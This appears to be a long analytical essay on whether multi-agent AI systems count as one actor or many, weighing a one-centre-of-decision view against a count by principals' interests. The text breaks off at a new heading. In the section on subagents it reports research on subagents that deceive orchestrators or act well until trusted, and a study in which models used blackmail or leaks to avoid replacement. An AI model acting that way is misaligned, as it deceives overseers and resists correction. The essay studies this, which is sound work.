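# Does a multi-agent system count as one social actor or as many?

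## The question, its terms and four test cases

A multi-agent system is a set of two or more artificial agents whose actions affect one another. In one such system, a company may run a program that splits a job into parts and a dozen more that carry them out. In another, delivery robots from five firms may have to get past each other on a city street. When someone makes a contract with a multi-agent system, competes with it or is harmed by it, it is often unclear whether they are dealing with one party or several. Writers in computer science, law and philosophy give different answers, partly because they disagree and partly because they are counting different things.

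*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with an invented story that shows the difficulty. In 2030 a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service built on another company's model. A cluster of small open-source agents probes the router, and the device that runs the home's automation coordinates with all of them. Three months later the FBI visits because the home network has been running through other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent named in the record of the decision. How many AI actors took part? The assistant and its copies might be one, since they started out identical, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The other company's model might be a separate actor or part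 of the same one.

The story is fiction, but swarms like this are already on sale. Arbel and his co-authors cite the developer of the model Kimi K2.5, which advertises up to 100 helper agents working on a single task. Ordinary businesses are further behind. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups and found that few deliberately connect agents to one another. Coding tools were the main exception. The report also notes that agents working for different people in one organisation can come into contact unintentionally through shared documents and calendars. The consultations covered a selection of firms in mid-2026, and the market changes fast.

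### The basic terms

In computing, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions toward a goal. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) uses a 1995 definition from Wooldridge and Jennings, which adds that the system acts autonomously, without a person directing each step. This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, Botti's simplest example. Reid and colleagues use a narrower one, in which a language model runs inside software that lets it plan, act, observe the result and start again. They point out that self-driving cars and chess engines also run in a similar loop, so agents need not be built on language models. Saying that an agent "plans" or "decides" describes a pattern in its behavior, without implying anything about whether it is conscious.

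The agents in a multi-agent system must be linked, whether by messages or just by a folder that they all read and write. Two agents that run side by side with no such link do not form a system. Definitions differ on what else is required. The textbook *Multiagent Systems*, by Shoham and Leyton-Brown, gives no precise definition, on the ground that earlier attempts contradict each other, and settles for autonomous entities with "diverging information or diverging interests, or both". Ten agents that all want the same thing but each see a different street would therefore qualify, so calling a system "multi-agent" leaves open how many parties it contains.

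An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context (the instructions and history it is working from). Reid and colleagues treat each instance as a separate agent, even when all the instances come from one design.

An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines the results. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, defines "agentic AI" in general as an orchestrator of this kind. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that a single agent can act autonomously without subagents. That seems right, and the description of an orchestrator still holds.

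Orchestration is weaker than central control, in which one decision-maker sets what all the agents do and can overrule any of them. In some customer-service systems, for example, a router passes a query to a specialist agent but need not have the power to correct what the specialist then does.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The word comes from law, where an "agent" is somebody who acts for somebody else. In computing, an agent only has to perceive and act, though in practice it usually acts for somebody too. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, expect most AI agents to be proxies for an owner, so that conflicts between agents will mirror conflicts between the people behind them. Principals have diverging goals when serving one of them better can mean serving another worse. Their goals seldom diverge completely. A textbook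 chapter, *Multiagent Framework*, gives the example of two neighbouring shops that both want a clean and inviting street but may compete for the same customers.

A social actor, such as a firm, is a unit that others treat as one party. It can make commitments, and others can deal with it and hold it to account. Boer and Sileno (2026), in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, observe that an organisation looks from outside like a single actor that consumes and produces things, and from inside like an arrangement of roles, employees, business units and partners. Both descriptions are accurate. They add that the law already takes the outside view in one respect, since it places obligations on the provider or deployer of an AI system as a single legal entity, however many parts the system has.

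### Programs, decision-makers and parties

In a multi-agent system, the number of running programs, the number of decision-makers and the number of parties others must deal with can all differ, but they are easy to confuse.

Counting the programs in a system is not a simple engineering matter. Hardware is little help, because a single conversation with a language model can jump between chips in different parts of the world, as Arbel and colleagues note. Ten instances of one model are one program if we count designs and ten if we count running copies. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, argue that much of the writing about these models assumes a way to tell one from another but never supplies it, and they propose a framework with four levels. The number of programs also reveals little about what a system can do. *Mind The Gap* ties the capacity for real-world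 harm to the tools a system may use and the loop it runs in, and treats the number of language models involved as irrelevant.

Counting decision-makers means finding where actions are chosen. In their survey *Multiagent Systems*, Stone and Veloso (2000) consider a group of robots that send everything they sense to one central process and receive their actions from it. They count this as a single agent, the central process, however many robots it controls. They also note that a multi-agent system can run on a single processor.

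Many real systems fall between one actor and many. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications*, define a multi-agent system as one with several independent decision-makers, but they include centralised systems, in which the agents form one cluster around a control centre that determines which of them coordinate with each other. How much each agent still decides for itself varies from system to system, so the question of how many decision-makers there are may have no clear answer, even when we know exactly how the agents are connected.

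The number of parties in a system depends on how outsiders may treat it, and can be larger or smaller than the number of decision-makers. A company with nine directors on its board is still one party to its suppliers. When one person runs two companies, the companies are still separate parties, so a supplier to one cannot simply bill the other.

The dispute over social actors is about parties. Programs and decision-makers serve as evidence, and much of the disagreement is over how much weight to give them. When a computer scientist calls a system "one agent", they usually mean that it has one decision-maker. To conclude that it is also one party, we have to assume that whoever decides is the one others must deal with.

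### Ten delivery vans

An invented example helps keep these apart. Ten delivery vans work in the same city, and each has a software agent that drives it and picks its route and stops. (Yang and Zhai draw a similar contrast between in-vehicle agents that each optimise their own trip and a city-level system that coordinates all traffic.) The vans, software and streets stay the same throughout, and only two facts change.

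The four test cases vary in ownership and command. Either one owner takes the earnings of all ten vans, or ten owners have one van each and compete for the same customers. In each case, either a dispatcher, itself an AI agent, tells every van's agent what to do and can overrule it, or the vans' agents coordinate among themselves without a dispatcher.

Existing classifications tend to use one of these facts and leave the other unspecified. Reid and colleagues sort systems by who governs them: one organisation, several under shared rules, or no common authority. Sun and colleagues sort them by whether coordination runs through a centre. Combining the two facts gives four cases.

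| | A dispatcher commands all ten vans | No dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | Company fleet: almost everyone says "one" | Self-organising fleet: opinion divides |
| Ten competing owners | Shared dispatcher: opinion divides | Independent vans: almost everyone says "many" |

Suppose that vans 3 and 7 reach the last free loading bay at the same moment. In the company fleet, the dispatcher sends van 3 in and holds van 7 back. The owner earns from both vans, so loses nothing whichever goes first. In the self-organising fleet, the two vans exchange messages and one gives way. The owner is again indifferent, but nobody gave an order. Among the independent vans, whichever gets the bay gains at the other's expense, and no one has the authority to decide between them. The shared dispatcher gives an order, as in the company fleet, but the vans have different owners, so the owner of van 3 profits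 and the owner of van 7 loses.

The company fleet causes little argument. Stone and Veloso's centrally run robots are close to it, and Yang and Zhai take up nearly the same case when they ask whether several reconnaissance drones with one central decision unit are one agent or many. They answer that the drones are distributed sensors of a single agent. Neither pair specifies who owns the machines. A reader naturally supposes one owner, and with one owner it hardly matters whether we were counting decision-makers or parties, because both come to one. (The fit is not exact: the vans have driving agents of their own, where the drones only feed information to the centre. But the dispatcher can overrule every one of them.)

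The independent vans are an equally easy case, but here the answer is many. Stone and Veloso hold that organisations with different, possibly conflicting goals and private information need separate agents to represent them. In their example, a tyre maker buys lug nuts from another company, and neither firm is likely to give its information or control to a system designer who represents the other. Ten rival van owners are in much the same position. They are ten decision-makers with ten sets of interests, so any count of parties based on either gives ten.

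In the remaining two cases, the number of decision-makers differs from the number of sets of interests. The shared dispatcher combines one decision-maker with ten sets of interests, and the self-organising fleet combines ten decision-makers with one set of interests. Most theories of what makes an actor agree on the easy cases, so we need a mixed case to find out which of these two facts a person is relying on.

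### What depends on the count, and four answers

The count affects accountability, which is the duty to answer for an outcome and take the consequences. If one of the vans injures a pedestrian, there is a single party to pursue if the vans are one actor, but if they are ten, somebody must first establish which of them did it. The count also determines the interaction opportunities, which are the chances for separate parties to trade, negotiate, compete, vote or share information. For example, two vans can bid against each other for a loading bay only if they are two parties.

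Four views on how to count recur in the literature:

- One centre of decision makes one actor, so ten vans under one dispatcher are a single party whoever owns them.
- There are as many actors as there are principals with separate interests, so ten competing owners mean ten parties whoever gives the orders.
- An actor is a coherent set of goals that persists over time, and its boundary need not follow the vans, the owners or the dispatcher.
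- The count depends on the purpose of counting, so the same ten vans may be one party to an insurer and ten to a traffic officer.

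## The view that one centre of decision makes one actor

On this view, we count actors by finding whoever makes the choices. The company fleet and the vans that share a dispatcher therefore each count as one actor. The self-organising fleet and the independent vans have no dispatcher, so each group counts as ten actors.

Yang and Zhai judge the reconnaissance drones this way because, they argue, an AI agent does not need a single body. They spend only two sentences on the question, in a section they call preliminary speculation.

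Still, there are good reasons to extend the verdict to the vans. Suppose the city wants them to stay off a bridge during repairs. A promise from the dispatcher covers all ten vans, but the city can't rely on a promise from van 3's agent if the dispatcher can send van 3 across anyway. Studying the dispatcher is also the better way to predict where the vans will be tomorrow, because the driving agents decide only details such as when to brake. And if the owner replaced all ten driving agents, the fleet could keep its routes and its promises, while a new dispatcher might change both.

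*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a similar distinction in passing, between coordination among the sub-components of one system and coordination across distinct agents. On the view discussed here, whatever the centre directs is a sub-component, which gives a test for telling the two apart.

### Ten vans as a single chooser

The formal version of the argument comes from the mathematics of planning. The standard model of one decision-maker is the Markov decision process. At each step the decision-maker observes the state of the world, picks an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. A stochastic game works the same way, except that several agents each pick an action and receive a reward.

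According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a stochastic game reduces to a Markov decision process if all the agents receive the same reward and one planner sees the full state and chooses for everybody. The planner picks a joint action, which specifies what each agent does next. The best result this planner can achieve equals the best that any combination of separate policies could achieve.

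If each van can wait, go straight, turn left, turn right, or stop to deliver, one van has five options, two vans have twenty-five joint actions, and ten vans have 5^10, or 9,765,625. The dispatcher's choice among these joint actions is much bigger than a lone driver's choice among five, but it has the same form, and one chooser still makes it.

A shared goal alone does not have this effect, as one of Garrido-Merchán's examples shows. Two agents each choose A, B or C and receive the same payoff. If both choose A they get 10, if both choose B they get 6, and if both choose C they get 4. A paired with B costs them 20, and any other mismatch gives nothing. A controller orders both to choose A and collects 10. Now let the agents learn separately by trial and error. While the partner is still choosing at random, A brings in an average of -3.33, B brings in -4.67 and C brings in 1.33. Each agent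 therefore drifts towards C, and the pair ends up with 4. They have no conflict of interest and they see the same world, yet they do not act as one chooser would. (A rule fixed in advance, "always choose A", would also have solved the problem.)

In practice no dispatcher works through ten million combinations. A van in the north of the city seldom affects one in the south, and Garrido-Merchán describes methods that use this fact to break the total reward into local terms and find the best joint action by passing messages between neighbours. If the map of who affects whom has no loops, two sweeps of messages are enough. Such messages could presumably run between the vans' own computers, and the "centre" would then be a calculation they share, with no separate machine running it. A defender of the view can accept this, provided that one procedure settles all ten moves. But we cannot always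 find the centre by looking for a separate dispatcher.

The condition of equal rewards is harder to meet. It holds in the company fleet, where one owner takes all the earnings, but not under the shared dispatcher, where ten owners each have their own reward. Garrido-Merchán notes that when rewards differ, there is no single best joint policy, only equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The dispatcher can still choose a joint action, but somebody must first decide how much van 3's earnings count relative to van 7's. Once the dispatcher has a single score to maximise, it is again one decision-maker in mathematical terms, wherever the score came from. The reduction therefore supports counting one decision-maker, but it does not show how many parties the score represents.

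### One model playing every role

Many systems built on language models consist of several copies of one model with different instructions, such as a coder, a tester and a reviewer. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, one copy can do the work of them all in a single conversation. When the tester's turn comes, the system adds the tester's instructions to the conversation, and the same model continues as the tester.

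Proposition 1 of the paper has three conditions:

- The tools that the agents use give the same result whenever they get the same input.
- The rule for who goes next depends only on the visible history and the tools' results.
- The model picks its words by a fixed rule, or both arrangements draw on the same random numbers.

If these conditions hold, the single conversation produces the same transcripts, with the same probabilities, as the separate agents. At each step, both arrangements give the same model the same instructions and history, so each possible reply has the same probability in both. Since this is true at every step, it is true of the whole run.

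The researchers compared the two arrangements on test sets in coding, mathematics, question answering, shopping and travel planning, mostly with the model GPT-4o mini. The workflows came from two programs that design them automatically, the existing AFlow and the researchers' own OneFlow. With OneFlow's workflows, the single conversation matched or beat the separate agents on all six main tests, by at most 0.7 percentage points. With AFlow's, it scored a point higher on one coding test, tied on the other, and scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on the remaining four. The single conversation was often cheaper, because a model can reuse its stored calculations for text it has already read. On one question-answering test, the estimated cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53. GPT-4o mini is now an old model, so the scores are limited evidence about current systems, but the proof does not depend on which model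 is used.

One kind of system the proposition doesn't cover is a workflow that mixes different models, because a single model generally won't give the same replies as all of them. The researchers tested a workflow combining GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it mostly scored no higher than the best single-model workflow. They regard this test as a pilot and expect well-designed mixtures to do better.

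The other exception, agents with private contexts, is more important here. The proof assumes that every role reads the same history, which was not quite true in the experiments. On an open model, Qwen-3 8B, AFlow's separate agents received an average of 2,302 tokens (words or parts of words) of input, while the single conversation received 3,269. The single agent thus had information that the separate agents lacked, and the researchers credit this fuller context for OneFlow's small gains. The experiments show that the two arrangements often score about the same, which is a weaker result than the identical behavior in the proposition.

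The proposition is good evidence that the number of running copies is a poor guide to the number of actors, since the same transcript can come from one copy or from six. It gives less support to the one-centre view, because it is about the text a system produces and applies whether or not anyone in the system has the power to give orders. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent that run on the same model and read the same history could satisfy all three conditions while serving different people.

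Other ways of dividing the work do change the results. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent workflows with a single controller on 3,302 tasks, using GPT-4.1 for all of them. Unlike in the test above, the controller did not copy the workflows' steps. It got 76.65% of the tasks right, while one workflow scored 79.70% and the other five scored between 67.89% and 74.94%. Fu and colleagues also traced 371 mathematics problems through one of the weaker workflows, in which several roles discuss an answer. Between the first expert's answer and the final output, 36 answers went from right to wrong and six went from wrong to right. In one example, the correct answer was still present in the roles' replies but missing from the final output.

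### A controller that cannot see

A controller can act only on the information it receives. For example, suppose vans 3 and 7 are on opposite sides of the city. Each sees the toss of its own fair coin and must say how the other van's coin landed, and they succeed only if both are right. A controller who sees both coins and tells each van what to answer succeeds every time.

Without messages, van 3 learns nothing about van 7's coin from its own, so whatever rule it follows, it will be right half the time. The two vans succeed only when both are right, so they can succeed at most half the time. They can reach that limit by agreeing beforehand that each will name the face on its own coin, since both are then right whenever the coins match. If they guess independently at random, they succeed a quarter of the time.

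A dispatcher normally has both authority and information, but this example lets us separate their effects. Suppose the dispatcher can give the vans any standing order, but only before the coins land. With complete authority over the vans, it can raise their success rate from a quarter to a half, which is no more than the vans could achieve by agreeing on a rule themselves. To guarantee success, it must also see the coins and reach the vans in time.

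The loss can be smaller than this. Garrido-Merchán describes two rescuers looking for a victim behind one of two doors. Each gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the correct door, lose 10 if both enter the wrong one, and pay a penalty if they enter different doors. A planner who sees both signals averages 6.0. If the penalty is 2, rescuers who decide separately do nearly as well by following their own signals, averaging 5.36. If the penalty is 20, the best they can do is ignore the signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, so the loss from deciding separately depends on how bad it is to choose different doors.

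Economists use the word "team" for such a group, whose members want the same outcome but have different information. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams to work out what each member should observe, report and do. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) cites Radner's work from 1962 and studies AI planners in which specialists report to a coordinator. In its main example, a service centre can handle eleven of its twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the other. A specialist can send one yes-or-no report. If it reports that a particular provider is available, the plan is finished. If it sends an equally short and accurate report that some provider is available, the coordinator still has to open the record to find out which one.

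Ao and colleagues split the coordinator's risk of failure into two parts. The coordinator can reduce one part by making better use of the reports it already has, but only new information can reduce the other. Suppose two providers are free at the same hour, and the reports leave ten hours equally likely. If the coordinator may make only two yes-or-no checks, it will name the right hour at most three times in ten, however well it reasons.

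Private information also makes planning much harder to compute. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared around 2000, consider one planner who writes the policies of several agents in advance. Each agent must then act on what it alone observes. They ask how hard it is to tell whether a plan of a given value exists:

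| Who acts on what | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | Solvable in polynomial time |
| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete; exact methods take exponential time |
| Two or more agents that each see a different part | NEXP-complete; no polynomial-time method exists, and exact methods probably need doubly exponential time |

The proof helps explain the jump in difficulty. It starts from the problem of covering a huge grid with tiles that must fit their neighbours, and turns it into a task for two agents. Each agent learns one randomly chosen position and must name a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. To be sure of avoiding a penalty, the agents need answers that would fit together for every possible pair of positions, so each agent's policy has to contain a complete and consistent tiling. A single planner writes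 both policies, but the difficulty remains because each agent then has to act on its own.

These results describe the worst cases of finding a perfect plan, but a delivery company will accept a good one. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify easier classes of problem, including some solvable in polynomial time. They also find that communication can improve the agents' performance, although it does not change the worst-case difficulty of any class they studied.

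A defender of the one-centre view can reply with a theorem by Nayyar and colleagues. As Garrido-Merchán presents it, the theorem rewrites many team problems as problems for one fictitious coordinator. The coordinator has only the information that all the agents share, so it issues rules that specify an action for everything an agent might privately observe. In the coin example, each van has four possible rules: always heads, always tails, same as mine, and opposite of mine. The coordinator chooses among sixteen pairs of rules, and the best pair succeeds half the time. The separated vans therefore reduce to one decision-maker, but the reduction soon becomes unwieldy. With three agents that each have eight possible private observations and four actions, the coordinator faces about 280 trillion combinations of rules at a single step.

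I think this reply proves too much, because we can also write down a fictitious coordinator for the self-organising fleet, which has no dispatcher. If rewriting a system this way were enough to make it one actor, it would no longer matter whether the system had a centre. The view requires an actual controller that receives information from the vans and sends them orders while they work.

A dispatcher's poor information does not turn it and its vans into ten parties. A bank still treats a company whose branches cannot phone each other as one company, but it does so because the company is one legal entity, not because it has one centre of decision. If we count actors by who decides, the decisions that vans make themselves when they act on private information between orders also matter.

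### Subagents with something to hide

Ao and colleagues assume that the specialists report accurately. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, ask what happens if they do not. They borrow from the economics of delegation, in which a boss hires a worker whose effort and honesty the boss cannot fully observe. (Economists call the boss "the principal", so in their paper an orchestrator can be the principal of its subagents. Here the word keeps its narrower sense.)

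Rauba and colleagues base their argument on two premises. First, subagents know things that the orchestrator does not. Each works in its own context, its internal calculations are hard to interpret, and it may reveal little of its reasoning. The orchestrator could try to read everything, but its own context is limited and models tend to lose information in long texts. There would also be little point in delegating if monitoring took no effort. Second, subagents may develop goals that differ from the orchestrator's. When both premises hold, the system may fall short of what the orchestrator intended, which they call agency loss. They think private information is harmless on its own, because a subagent with the same goal will report truthfully. But this is true only if the subagent is able to report, as the coin example shows.

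Economists distinguish two forms of the problem. Moral hazard is hidden action, as when a subagent accepts a testing job, skips half the tests and reports that all is well. Adverse selection is hidden information about what kind of agent the subagent is, as when it behaves well until it has gained trust and access, then uses them for its own ends. Rauba and colleagues match these to what AI safety researchers call covert subversion and deferred subversion.

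The paper reports no experiments of its own and relies on earlier studies of scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their users did not intend. In the most striking example, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested models in simulated settings. In at least some cases, models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goals. This is reasonable evidence that a model can act against the people it works for when the situation puts them in conflict, but it is weaker evidence about subagents and orchestrators. Rauba and colleagues describe a model supervising other models as a forward-looking case, and they offer little evidence of how often subagents deceive an orchestrator in ordinary work.

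Rauba and colleagues suggest that designers of multi-agent systems use tools such as incentives, reputation scores, audits and tournaments. In one of their examples, a mine owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. On a fixed wage the miner takes it easy, and the owner can expect to make $1,000. With a $100 bonus for finding gold, the miner works hard and the expected profit rises to about $1,433. A bonus makes sense only if the miner might otherwise do something else. If an orchestrator has to screen its subagents and reward them for honesty, it is treating them much like outsiders, and the system begins to look like several actors.

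### Control as a matter of degree

The defender can reply that no controller is perfect. Companies have employees who shirk, lie and steal, yet their customers still deal with one company. By this argument, a subagent that pursues a goal the orchestrator didn't give it shows a flaw in the centre's control. It becomes a second centre only when the orchestrator can no longer detect and correct what it does.

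Engineers' descriptions of their systems give some support for treating control this way. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) treat the distribution of authority as one of several settings that a designer can change without changing the agents. Other settings include who may send messages to whom and how the system combines the agents' outputs. The researchers tested five arrangements of one model on 100 forecasting questions. Three of their five predictions about the results held up, but the differences between pairs of arrangements were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study is better evidence that control is adjustable than of what each setting does.

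If control comes in degrees, we need a way to tell how much a dispatcher has. The arguments so far suggest four signs.

| Sign | Strong control | Weak control |
|---|---|---|
| Power to overrule | The dispatcher can change any van's move before the van makes it | The dispatcher suggests a route and the van's agent may refuse |
| Visibility | The dispatcher learns what each van sees and does in time to respond | Each van sends a short report at the end of the day |
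| Shared memory | All the vans work from one record of orders, promises and events | Each van keeps its own notes |
| Power to stop an agent | The dispatcher can halt a van at once, and the van cannot prevent it | The dispatcher has to ask the van's agent to shut itself down |

Of these signs, the power to overrule is the closest to what the view means by a centre of decision, but it is of little use without visibility, since a dispatcher cannot correct a mistake it never hears about. The other two signs are weaker evidence, because rival firms can share a traffic map and remain rivals, and a police officer can stop any van in the city without becoming part of its fleet.

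Real systems often score high on one sign and low on another. Fu and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, which describes subagents with separate context windows and limited permissions. Separate contexts reduce what the agents share and what the orchestrator sees, but limited permissions strengthen control by restricting what a subagent can do, even when nobody is monitoring it.

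Whether one centre of decision makes one actor also depends on the system's size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a design with one supervisor as easy to follow and debug, because an engineer can inspect the supervisor's decisions. But all the text has to pass through the supervisor, which becomes a bottleneck and a single point of failure, and the guide recommends the design for small teams of three to five agents. An orchestrator with a hundred helpers may keep formal power over all of them while receiving very little information about what each one does.

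If control is a matter of degree, however, the test needs a threshold and is no longer simple. Courts face a similar difficulty when they decide whether a company controls the people who work through it. The degree of control can also change during a job. If the dispatcher loses radio contact for an hour, the vans decide for themselves until contact returns, and it would be odd to say that one actor became ten and then one again. A defender can avoid this by counting according to the standing arrangement, but then the test is no longer who is making the decisions at the time.

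The table does not include ownership. A dispatcher for one company's fleet and a dispatcher shared by separate owners can have exactly the same powers, view of the streets and records, so a defender of the one-centre view will give the same count for both. The owner of van 7 has good reason to object to that count when the shared dispatcher has just given the last loading bay to van 3.

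## The view that there are as many actors as principals with separate interests

Counting the vans as one party leaves out the loss to van 7's owner. On the second view, we count the principals whose interests can diverge, so ten competing owners are ten actors with or without a dispatcher, and a single owner is one actor even if no one directs the vans.

The argument for this view is that agents serve their owners. Yang and Zhai describe most AI agents as assets of an owner who switches them on, powers, maintains and eventually retires them, and benefits from their decisions. If van 3's agent gives up a loading bay for $20, the $20 goes to van 3's owner. If the owner installs another developer's software, the next deal still concerns the same person's money. But if the owner sells the van, the same software with the same memory starts bargaining for somebody else. Predicting what van 3's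 agent will accept therefore requires knowing who owns the van. If one person owns both vans, a payment from van 7 to van 3 leaves that person with the same amount of money.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) foresaw the same situation for software assistants in *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*. An agent on your home computer that sets up a meeting has to deal with the other attendees' agents. Even if all the agents are copies of one program, each should try for an hour that suits its own user.

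Yang and Zhai generalise this in their Principle VI, which holds that AI agents cooperate and compete in the interests of their respective stakeholders. The principle depends on the agents being "altruistic", which here means that they serve humans and not themselves. An altruistic agent can still be ruthless towards everyone except its owner. For example, people who use AI to polish their résumés or to get scarce event tickets gain an advantage over others who want the same jobs or seats. The conflict is between the people, and Yang and Zhai extend the point to corporate bidding and international negotiations. They support the principle with examples and no experiments. (Their verdict on the drones is compatible with it if the drones have one owner.)

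### Dropping the assumption of benevolence

Early researchers in distributed AI had little reason to ask whose interests an agent served. According to Rosenschein and Genesereth's *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985), nearly all assumed that agents had identical or non-conflicting goals, so each agent would share its data and carry out any task another requested. They named this the benevolent agent assumption.

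They dropped the assumption because agents in the real world often have goals of their own. One of their examples is an automated secretary that has to agree on a schedule with another secretary while representing its owner's wishes. They borrowed the payoff table from game theory to study such cases. In the table below, adapted from one of theirs, two agents each choose A or B at the same time, and the first agent's payoff is listed first.

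| | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses A | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| First agent chooses B | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |

The first agent does better with A whatever the second does. The second can work this out, so it chooses B, and both get 2. Both would prefer the outcome that gives them 3 and 5, but without a binding promise the first agent could switch to A and get 4.

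Rosenschein and Genesereth therefore let the agents make deals. Each agent submits a set of outcomes that it would accept, and any outcome in both sets can become the deal. If there are several, a fair arbiter picks one. The agents must then carry out the deal. Suppose each agent offers every outcome that gives it a payoff above 2. With the first agent's payoff listed first, the first agent offers (4, 1) and (3, 5), and the second offers only (3, 5), so that becomes the deal.

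Now suppose both agents work for one owner, who keeps the total. The four outcomes are worth 5, 4, 8 and 1 to the owner, who wants the 8. The moves and the numbers haven't changed, but the agents have nothing to bargain over because neither has a separate payoff to protect. This is a good formal reason to count parties by their interests. It doesn't show that those interests must belong to a human or a company, since Rosenschein and Genesereth assign the payoffs to the agents and mention owners only in some of their examples.

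### Common goals and common designers

In *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (1994), Durfee and Rosenschein tried to clarify a distinction they thought the field was losing. They contrasted distributed problem solving, in which agents work together on a given problem, with multi-agent systems, in which each agent pursues its own benefit. The term "multi-agent system" is now used more broadly. They offered three accounts of the difference and left it to other researchers to decide which was correct.

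On the first account, distributed problem solving is a special case of a multi-agent system, and researchers had proposed three tests for it:

- **Benevolence.** The agents want to help each other whenever they can. In a scheme called the Contract Net, an agent announces a task, the others give honest estimates of how well they would do it, and the best bidder gets the task without any payment.
- **Common goals.** The agents all value the same outcome. In one project, sensors in different places combined their local maps into a single map of vehicle movements.
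- **A central designer.** One designer builds the agents and gives them their goals. Durfee and Rosenschein note that this test takes in the other two, because such a designer would normally want the agents to help each other towards a shared goal.

The test of common goals is the closest to this view. The designer test can give a different answer. If ten rival owners all bought their driving software from one developer, the agents would have a single designer, but each would still try to earn money for its own owner. Durfee and Rosenschein discuss a related case, in which the designer lays down only general laws and leaves each agent free to follow its own plans, but they don't settle whether such agents are solving a problem together.

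They also point out that an observer could not classify a system just by watching it, because agents with a common goal can still distract each other or work at cross purposes. Similarly, two vans from one company may accidentally block each other at a loading bay, while vans from rival companies may take turns. To count the parties involved, the observer would have to find out who owns the vans.

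On their second account, the two fields study different stages of one process. Multi-agent research explains how self-interested agents come to deal with each other reliably, and distributed problem solving uses that reliability to get a job done. On the third account, the labels describe research programmes rather than systems. Researchers in one programme might ask whether a joint planning method still works when agents lie, and researchers in the other whether it still works when messages get lost. If the third account is right, one system can belong to both programmes, and the 1994 paper gives only weak support to the idea that systems with common goals and systems with separate goals are two different kinds.

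### When a group is one principal

A principal can be an organisation whose members have different interests, which raises the problem of where to stop dividing it into separate parties. A delivery company, for example, may have thousands of shareholders who disagree about dividends and risk. If every difference in interests makes a separate party, it is not obvious why the company should count as one.

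In *Games Real Actors Play* (1997), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes collective actors, which depend on their members' preferences, from corporate actors, which are largely independent of them. Suppose the ten van owners form an association. If it can act only as the owners vote each time, it is a collective actor, and a city official would have to know what the ten owners want to predict its next move. If the owners instead give it money, a manager and a charter, it may become a corporate actor with a policy that several members dislike. We can then reasonably count the association as one principal, as we do the delivery company.

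Scharpf's categories don't explain how a group gets from one state to the other. Gehring and Marx (2023) complain in *Group Actors* that his typology lacks a theory of collective actors. They discuss work by Coleman and Vanberg, in which members create a corporate actor by pooling resources and setting rules for how to use them. Gehring and Marx themselves describe collective actors by how much autonomy they have and how many resources they control. Both are matters of degree, so the owners' association could move gradually from ten parties to one.

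There is also a practical reason to treat a group as a single player. Scharpf (1991) observed that real people cannot cope with the complexity of games with many players, so he asked when it is legitimate to treat companies, coalitions and looser groups as one. An official may find it easier to negotiate with one association than with ten owners, but that does not make the owners' interests the same.

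### The boundary between organisations

The idea that the boundaries between parties are the boundaries between principals also appears in recent advice on running AI agents. In a report published by the Gradient Institute in August 2026, Reid and colleagues call the boundary that each link between agents crosses "the central variable for governance".

One of its cases is a company that processes claims with its own agents. A triage agent passes the details of each claim and the supporting documents to an assessment agent. The company sets both agents' goals and permissions and can change them at any time. If it sends an agent into a marketplace shared with other firms, it controls only its own side of each link and relies on a contract or the platform's rules for the rest. On the open internet, there may be no agreed rules.

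A company can also cross a boundary without meaning to. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers changes when a customer uses an AI browser or a personal agent. In the claims example, the company may think all the agents in the system are its own when one of them is working for the claimant. That agent tries to get the claim paid, while the assessment agent checks whether the company owes the money. The claimant's agent brings another party's interests into the system, which fifty more of the company's own agents would not do.

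If an AI vendor runs the company's agent or the model behind it, Reid and colleagues regard the company and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent, so they do not draw a boundary every time two firms are involved. This fits the principal-based view, because the agent still handles claims for the company.

The fit is imperfect, however, because Reid and colleagues classify systems by the rules and authority that bind the agents, and the one-centre view also relies on authority. Authority and interests usually have the same boundaries, but these can differ inside an organisation. If two employees' assistants compete for the same meeting room, one company governs both assistants, but each serves a different person. That difference matters to the employee who ends up without a room, even though a supplier can ignore it and deal with the company as one party.

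### One principal with opposing agents

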